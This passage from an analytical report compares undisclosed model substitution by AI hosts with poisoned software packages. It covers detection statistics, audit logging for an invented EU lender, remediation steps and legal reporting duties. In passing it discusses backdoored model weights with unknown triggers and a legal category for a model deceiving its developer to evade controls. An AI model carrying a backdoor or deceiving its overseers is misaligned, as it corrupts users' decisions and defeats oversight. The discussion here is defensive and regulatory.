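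This also explains why two of the substitutions came out quickly. OpenAI's server had written the replacement model's name to a log on the subscriber's computer, and Anthropic had described its safeguard in a public document. Backdoored weights are a different kind of exception, because anyone can download the file but nobody can read it the way they read code.

PyPI now advises developers to take advantage of quick discovery by using a *dependency cooldown*, a setting that makes an installer ignore releases younger than, for example, three days. People found every malicious release in the table well within that time. The setting also delays urgent security fixes unless the developer overrides it, and it relies on other people to examine new releases first. Some of those people might be victims, as at FutureSearch, so discovery could slow a little if everyone waited. Waiting wouldn't help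 a customer of an endpoint, because nobody else is examining the replies in the meantime.

Defenders can also discover a malicious release quickly but miss the much longer intrusion behind it. Datadog Security Labs notes that TeamPCP had already moved through Trivy, npm, Aqua's internal code and Checkmarx, another security company, before it reached PyPI. At LiteLLM in October, an attacker used an unrevoked key to enter an internal tool 11 days before the malicious release, and apparently nobody noticed until afterwards. Working out the consequences takes time too, and Grafana Labs finished its internal investigation of the TanStack attack on 27 May, 16 days after the releases.

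### Noticing and being believed

Detection delay lasts until someone who can act learns of the problem, which may be long after the first person notices it. PyPI quarantined LiteLLM 72 minutes after the first report, and that wait made up almost half of the total exposure. Telnyx took 1 hour and 57 minutes, even though reports from a trusted group had triggered an automatic quarantine. Claude's users complained for weeks in August 2025 before Anthropic opened an investigation.

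Someone who reports a suspicious package can point to the file, and the registry can check it. A Claude user could show Anthropic a bad answer, but the right model might have given the same answer while working properly. Even in software, a lone report may need confirmation. Hartman (2026) reports in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* that Checkmarx confirmed a single researcher's earlier claim that attackers had compromised one of its plugins.

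### When a passed check ends the inquiry

A login with a stolen key succeeds, and so does a request to a substituted model. Monitoring for failures, such as wrong passwords or mismatched hashes, therefore gives nobody a reason to investigate. Leaked credentials often keep working for months. Verizon's 2025 breach report, as quoted by ASIS International, found that organisations took a median of 94 days to deal with secrets leaked in GitHub repositories.

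If this were the main cause of delay, breaches through valid accounts should take longer to discover than other breaches. The best-known annual statistics only partly support this. IBM's (2026) figures cover 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. On average, they took 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*. For abuse of valid accounts, Enzoic's *The Rising Cost of Trusted Access* (2026) gives IBM's averages as 179 and 64 days.

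Enzoic, which promotes continuous credential monitoring, correctly warns that such abuse "can remain undetected for months", but the average breach remained undetected four days longer than breaches involving such abuse. Supply-chain compromises took 258 days from start to containment, according to Cycode, compared with IBM's overall average of 247. That difference is too small to support much of a conclusion without knowing how widely the cases varied.

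Mandiant, Google's incident response business, reports a far shorter delay. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median *dwell time*, the time from intrusion to detection, of 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. This needn't contradict IBM's 183 days, because Mandiant's figure is a median and IBM's is an average. For example, five breaches that went undetected for 3, 9, 14, 60 and 829 days have a median of 14 and an average of 183. The two companies also study different cases, and Mandiant's include ransomware attacks, in which the attackers themselves told the victim 44% of the time.

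How long an intruder goes undiscovered seems to depend more on the intruder's purpose than on the credential. Mandiant found a median of 122 days before discovery both for espionage and for North Koreans who had obtained IT jobs at the victim company. It also found that some intruders stay for more than a year, often by relying on legitimate credentials instead of custom malware. Like a spy, a host that swaps models to save money wants to stay unnoticed. This suggests that discovery would take a long time, but we can't estimate how long from these statistics because they don't cover model substitution.

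Verizon's 2026 report is less useful here because its published figures mostly cover how intruders get in. Security Point Break (2026) reports that the first step was credential abuse in 13% of cases and software flaws in 31%. Part of the fall in credential abuse came from a change in Verizon's categories.

Verizon looked at the timing of password-stealing malware infections and credential leaks before ransomware attacks. SpyCloud reports that 73% of the victims studied had one or the other in the previous year, half of them within 95 days of the attack. But small organisations in the data had a median of seven leaks a year, so many would have had one in any 95-day period. The timing therefore doesn't show that the leaks led to the attacks.

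### How many requests a comparison needs

A provider that checks quality as well as credentials still has to separate a substitution from ordinary variation. Suppose the right model succeeds at 90% of tasks and the wrong one at 70%. If a share *ε* of requests goes to the wrong model, the overall success rate is

*p*₂ = 0.9(1 − *ε*) + 0.7*ε* = 0.9 − 0.2*ε*.

The August 2025 routing fault began with *ε* = 0.8%. At that rate, success falls from 90% to 89.84%, or by 0.16 percentage points. To detect the fall by comparing a period before the fault with a period after it began, the provider needs about

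*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

requests in each period, where *p*₁ is the original 90%. The factor 7.85 corresponds to a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power. The result is about 556,000 requests. In the worst hour, when *ε* was 16%, success would have fallen by 3.2 points, and about 1,570 requests would have been enough. A common shortcut, *n* = 16*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)², gives roughly 560,000 and 1,400.

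If Harrow's agent handled 1,000 letters a week, Harrow would need more than ten years of letters on each side of the change to detect the smaller fault. Anthropic serves millions of users and could easily collect enough requests, but it would have to know whether each answer had succeeded. Many users who get a bad answer just try again.

The 70% is an assumption, since Anthropic has not published how much worse the misrouted answers were. If the wrong model succeeded 85% of the time, the comparison would need almost nine million requests in each period. The formula also assumes that requests are independent, which is false under sticky routing, and that users' tasks are equally hard in both periods. A slight shift toward harder programming tasks could lower success by 0.16 points even without a fault. Anthropic later admitted that it had "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations".

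### No record of which model answered

The comparison needs so many requests mainly because good and bad answers are mixed together. If the provider has a reliable record of which server produced each answer, it can compare 90% with 70% directly, and about 60 scored answers from each kind of server are enough. At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, collecting 60 misrouted answers would take about 7,500 requests, while the before-and-after test needs more than a million.

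Providers can keep this record themselves, but customers usually have only the model name in the reply.

A record is also useless if someone deletes it before anyone checks it. Mandiant found that intrusions using a backdoor called BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average, while companies commonly keep logs for 90. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) points out that these companies can't see how the intruder got in or how far the intrusion went. Customers who keep model replies for 90 days have the same problem. By the time Novita's mistake ended, after 167 days, they would have lost the replies from the first 77.

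### Faults that come and go

A user who suspects a bad answer will often send the same prompt again. If only 0.8% of requests go to the wrong model, a new session will almost certainly reach the right one, and the user may conclude that nothing was wrong. If the user does complain, other people who test the service will probably get good answers too.

In spring 2026, each of the three changes to Claude Code affected different requests on a different schedule. Anthropic says the combined effect looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Some of its staff were using a test version rather than the one customers had. Even in the public version, the discarded-reasoning bug stayed hidden in most command-line sessions, and engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic has promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version. That should help them find faults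 that affect everyone, but they may still miss one that affects a few requests in a thousand.

### Conversations that engineers cannot read

The privacy rules that slowed Anthropic's 2025 investigation are looser for conversations that users submit as feedback, and Anthropic says specific examples helped it isolate the faults. But people submit a conversation only if they notice something wrong, so they are least likely to submit a plausible answer from the wrong model.

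Customers who choose Zero Data Retention accept a similar trade-off. A host that keeps its promise can't check old prompts and replies when a customer complains. This is a reason for customers to keep their own copies rather than for hosts to keep more. The host could still record which model handled each request without storing any text.

### Reasons not to look or tell

Security companies such as Socket and StepSecurity have a strong incentive to find malicious packages, because they sell protection against them and each discovery promotes their products. Far fewer companies make money by proving that a host ran a smaller model than it advertised. Academics did the most thorough audit of resellers.

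Sellers often have a reason not to check what they are selling. A reseller that tests its cheapest supplier might have to drop that supplier or tell customers what they had been buying. Even an honest provider that finds a small fault nobody has noticed may expect announcing it to be more embarrassing than quietly fixing it. Buyers can be reluctant to check too, since a researcher who looks into an old reseller account might discover that a published result is wrong.

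Anthropic's two postmortems are evidence against the most cynical version of this argument, since they describe the company's mistakes in more detail than anyone could have forced it to disclose. But both followed weeks of public complaints, so they can't show what Anthropic or any other provider does about a fault that customers never noticed.

### Only discovered cases can be counted

The table includes only cases discovered by the date it was compiled. This leaves out cases whose delays extend past that date, so the average delay in the table tends to be shorter than the true average.

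Suppose ten more hosts start swapping models each month, and people discover half of the swaps after one month and the other half after three years. At the end of the first year, an investigator would know of about 55 cases, all discovered after one month, and might conclude that customers notice quickly. But another 65 swaps would still be undetected, and the average delay across all swaps would be 18.5 months.

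The annual breach reports have the same limitation. IBM's sample contains only organisations that know they had a breach, and Mandiant can investigate only intrusions that somebody has noticed. Verizon's count of confirmed breaches rose from 12,195 to more than 22,000 in a year, according to SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). But Verizon pools records from many sources, as Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes, so this count could have nearly doubled even if the true number of breaches did not.

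The missing cases probably make substitution look faster to discover, relative to poisoning, than it is. Scanners examine new packages whether or not anyone complains, while hardly anyone routinely tests endpoints. Still, the packages in the table may also be the easier ones to catch, since the attackers made mistakes at both LiteLLM and TanStack. A malicious release that did nothing until it reached one chosen company might not be on any list.

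Waiting for complaints can't reveal how common substitution is. Someone would have to test randomly chosen endpoints, repeatedly and without warning, and publish the results whether or not they found substitution. Neither of the two reseller audits is known to have met all these conditions.

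## Repair, disclosure and legal duties after discovery

A model substitution and a poisoned package need very different repairs. A substitution puts another model's answers into the customer's records without harming its machines. A poisoned package may give an attacker access to those machines and every secret on them while leaving the records correct.

### Why revoking the original credential is not enough

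If Harrow Mutual's host had been running a smaller model, revoking Harrow's API key would not help. Nobody stole the key, a new one would connect to the same endpoint, and the smaller model's claims assessments would still be in Harrow's files.

Revoking a stolen publishing token stops further malicious releases, but attackers can still use the secrets they stole through earlier releases. They can also use one stolen credential to obtain others. By the time of LiteLLM's October release, revoking the forgotten key would not have disabled the three tokens obtained through it.

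Repair after poisoning therefore covers everything the malicious code could reach, and the order matters:

1. Disconnect every machine that installed the release, and copy its disk and logs before changing anything.
2. List every credential those machines could reach, including secrets in cloud password stores, whether or not there is any sign that someone has used them.
3. Shut the attackers out, then revoke the whole list at once and issue replacements from a machine that never ran the release. Replacing them over several days, as Aqua did, may let the attackers read the new ones.
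4. Rebuild the machines from files whose hashes someone recorded before the attack, and empty the build caches. Deleting the malicious package is not enough if it has installed a backdoor elsewhere.
5. Check what the machines published or signed while infected, and warn anyone who installed it.

A host that has loaded backdoored weights must replace the files, and its customers must review the model's answers. If nobody knows the trigger, every answer since the host loaded the weights is suspect.

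### A lender with 100,000 decisions to check

Tarn Credit, an invented lender in the EU, has used Corvid-70B to help decide 100,000 loan applications, with one request for each. Its host then admits that a routing fault sent 0.8% of requests to a smaller model. If Tarn's requests were typical, the smaller model answered about

100,000 × 0.008 = 800

of them. But if nobody recorded which model answered each request, Tarn can't rule out any application, and all 100,000 are suspect. At 15 minutes each, checking them by hand would take 25,000 hours.

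Tarn could instead send all 100,000 requests to the right model again and look only at the decisions that change. The difficulty is that Corvid-70B generates text partly at random, so some decisions would change even without a fault. Suppose the right model disagrees with its own earlier decision 3% of the time and with the smaller model's decision 12% of the time. The rerun would then change

99,200 × 0.03 + 800 × 0.12 = 2,976 + 96 = 3,072

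decisions. Only 96 of these, about 3%, would come from misrouted requests. With a record of which model answered, Tarn could rerun 800 requests and review 96 decisions, which would take 24 hours instead of 768.

About 24 of the 96 would probably have changed anyway (3% of 800), but Tarn can't tell which ones. It should review all 96, because each applicant was entitled to an assessment by the system Tarn had tested. If the review reverses a refusal, Tarn has to contact the applicant, who may have borrowed elsewhere on worse terms by then.

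Tarn's own evaluations also need checking, as does anything it built from the replies, such as training data for another model. A 0.8% fault would hardly change an average over thousands of independent test questions, but under sticky routing, a test run in one session could have gone entirely to the wrong model.

### The log fields that would have narrowed the review

Each field in Tarn's log either shortens the list of suspect applications or makes it possible to check the rest. For this example, assume 5% of the applications arrived while the fault was active.

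| Field recorded for each request | What Tarn can do with it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 100,000 suspect applications |
| Time | Exclude requests sent before or after the fault | 5,000 |
| The host's request number | Ask the host to look the request up in its routing records | About 800, if the host kept those records |
| Served model, as a hash of the weights plus the numerical precision | Find the misrouted requests without the host's help | About 800 |
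| Full prompt, reply, settings and version of Tarn's own software | Send the same request to the right model | 96 changed decisions |
| Application number and final decision | Find the applicant and see whether staff followed the model | The decisions to correct |

The served-model field is useful only if the program that loaded the weights fills it in. If a router copies the name from the incoming request, all 100,000 entries will list Corvid-70B, including the 800 for requests that a different model served. Even a correctly designed field depends on the host's honesty, unless trusted hardware backs it. If the host signed the entries, it would at least be unable to deny later what it reported.

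Tarn also has to keep the log long enough. The EU's AI Act will require companies to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, barely longer than the 167 days for which Novita misrouted requests. The Act also requires logging that helps to identify substantial modifications. It doesn't list the served model as a required field, but a log probably can't help to identify those modifications unless it records which model ran.

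### When each legal duty begins

Three recent laws require companies to report certain AI incidents.

| Law | Who must report | Applies from | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | 1 January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 on paper | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
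| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The EU date for Article 73 is misleading because the article probably has nothing to apply to before December 2027. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include assessing people's creditworthiness, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 is in a different chapter and kept its original date, but the postponed part includes the rules that decide which systems are high-risk.

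The Act also exempts systems already in service on the relevant date until their design changes significantly. If Tarn's system is one of these, a host that replaced its model might bring Tarn under the Act without Tarn knowing, because replacing the model could well be a significant design change.

### Whether a silent swap is a substantial modification

The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, defines a *substantial modification* as a change to an AI system after it reaches the market or enters service. The change counts only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment, the process of showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter its intended purpose.

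The definition does not mention secrecy. A fallback model that the provider had planned for and assessed would not count, even if customers never saw a notice. An unplanned swap to a much smaller model probably would, because accuracy is one of the requirements and a smaller model is likely to be less accurate. Tarn's system would still be assessing loans, so the swap would not change its purpose. An undisclosed 8-bit copy might change the accuracy too little to affect compliance. The legal test is therefore narrower than the test for model substitution, which depends only on whether the customer got the model it ordered.

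It is less clear who would be responsible. The definition concerns an AI *system*, while Corvid's host supplies a *model*. If Tarn built the loan system and uses it under its own name, Tarn is the system's provider, even though it rents the model. Under Article 25, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. Tarn could argue that the host had done so, but the host would reply that it never modified Tarn's system.

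Another part of Article 25 may help Tarn more. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Under the Omnibus, authorities can also impose fines for breaches of this duty. From December 2027, Tarn could use this duty to demand a served-model field from its host.

### Whether it is a serious incident

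A *serious incident* is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

A swap could easily qualify as a malfunction. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives "significant drops in accuracy" and unexpected behaviour as examples. One of its examples of indirect causation is a credit-scoring system that wrongly marks someone as unreliable, leading to a refused loan. Read alone, this example seems to make each of Tarn's wrongful refusals a reportable incident.

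The draft later says that companies should report only infringements that significantly interfere with fundamental rights "on a large scale". Its example is a credit system that excludes people who have names from a certain region or live in certain neighbourhoods. This is compatible with the earlier passage, because that one explains how a system can cause harm and this one defines which harm to report. A few dozen wrong refusals spread at random would probably not be reportable, but they might be if the smaller model had consistently rejected people from one neighbourhood.

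Tarn can't tell these two situations apart until it knows which applications the smaller model handled. The draft also treats a malfunction as a cause only if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. Tarn has to rerun the requests to find that out. It therefore needs the same log to make repairs and to work out whether it has to report.

The 15 days run from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer (the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the serious incident, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*, an online copy of the amended reporting rules. Learning about the swap would probably not start the 15 days if Tarn didn't yet know of any harm. Tarn can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. If Tarn had bought the loan system from another company, it could have to take on that company's reporting duties. *EU AI Act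 unpacked*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, says this happens when the deployer cannot reach the provider, including when the provider does not answer within 24 hours.

Under Article 73, a provider must also tell the authorities before it carries out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The draft's examples of such alterations include software updates, configuration changes and edited log files. Correcting a route or rebuilding a server could fall under this rule, so a provider should copy the evidence and notify the authorities before starting such work. The provider does not need the authorities' permission, so the rule need not delay an urgent repair for long. But Tarn's host could correct the routing before Tarn learned of the fault, and the evidence might then exist only in the host's records.

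A host that sold a false model across the EU could also commit a *widespread infringement*, which includes cases where one operator harms consumers in at least three member states through the same unlawful practice. The draft would require a report only if the infringement was also a serious incident. It also does not cover the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, who have had a separate duty since August 2025 to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

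### California and New York

The American laws concern catastrophes, and a silent swap would almost never qualify. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or have started to. Most resellers and hosts have never done so. The law defines four kinds of *critical safety incident*:

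- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

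The fourth definition covers deception by the model, so it does not apply when a company deceives its customers about which model answered. The first definition could cover an intruder who planted a backdoor in a frontier model's weights, but only after someone had died or been injured. A developer that found the backdoor before then would not have to report it under that definition, although other developers might badly need the warning.

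SB 53's publication rules are more relevant. They require a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report must include any generally applicable restrictions on the model's use, and a system card can serve as the report. Anthropic described Fable 5's hidden safeguard on page 13 of its system card, so the description was in a document the law accepts. The largest developers' own safety frameworks also set out how they decide when a modification is substantial, which gives them considerable freedom over smaller changes.

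The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. A false model name on an ordinary reply would not break this rule. A developer that falsely promised a visible notice for every safeguard against catastrophic misuse might break it, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition of a critical safety incident, so it leaves out the same cases. It differs mainly in how quickly developers must act. Developers have 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe so, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026). From January 2027, large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must also file a statement of their ownership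 and contacts every two years, but the statement does not cover which models serve which customers.

Under New York's RAISE Act, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Customers can't sue under the act, but it leaves their rights under other laws intact. They probably won't see the incident reports, because both states exempt the reports from public records requests and will publish only anonymised summaries.

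### Contract terms and consumer law

A customer who bought one model and received another must therefore rely mostly on older law. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. The commission asks whether a claim or omission would probably mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their decision, and it doesn't have to prove intent. A model's name clearly matters when a larger model costs several times as much. A reseller that advertises GPT-5 and serves a small open-weight model would have little defence, even if its own supplier had deceived it.

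EU law similarly bans misleading claims about a product's main characteristics, but this protects consumers, not businesses such as Tarn. A company may also change a consumer's digital service beyond what is needed to keep it as promised only if the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason, the consumer pays nothing extra, and the company clearly informs them. If the change makes the service noticeably worse, the consumer can usually cancel. A company that silently reroutes requests would have trouble meeting the requirement to inform consumers.

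Providers protect themselves by announcing changes or reserving the right to make them, as OpenAI did for Codex and Anthropic does for the software around its fixed models. Such terms can permit rerouting, but if a reply is labeled Corvid-70B and another model wrote it, a general warning elsewhere does not correct the label. The ruling on Anthropic's usage limits suggests that the placement of such a warning matters, but neither that case nor the class action over Claude's quality concerns a swapped model.

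As a business, Tarn would do better to settle the matter in its contract with the host. The contract could specify a fixed model release and its numerical precision, and forbid the host from using any other model unless the reply identifies it. It could also require the host to report misrouting within a few days and to keep its routing records for as long as Tarn keeps the applications.

The contract should also specify who pays for the review. Many service contracts limit compensation to the fees the customer has paid, or to part of them. If Tarn paid one cent per request, a refund for the 800 misrouted requests would be €8. Tarn would still pay for 24 hours of staff time to review the changed decisions, or for 768 hours if the host had kept no record of which model handled each request.
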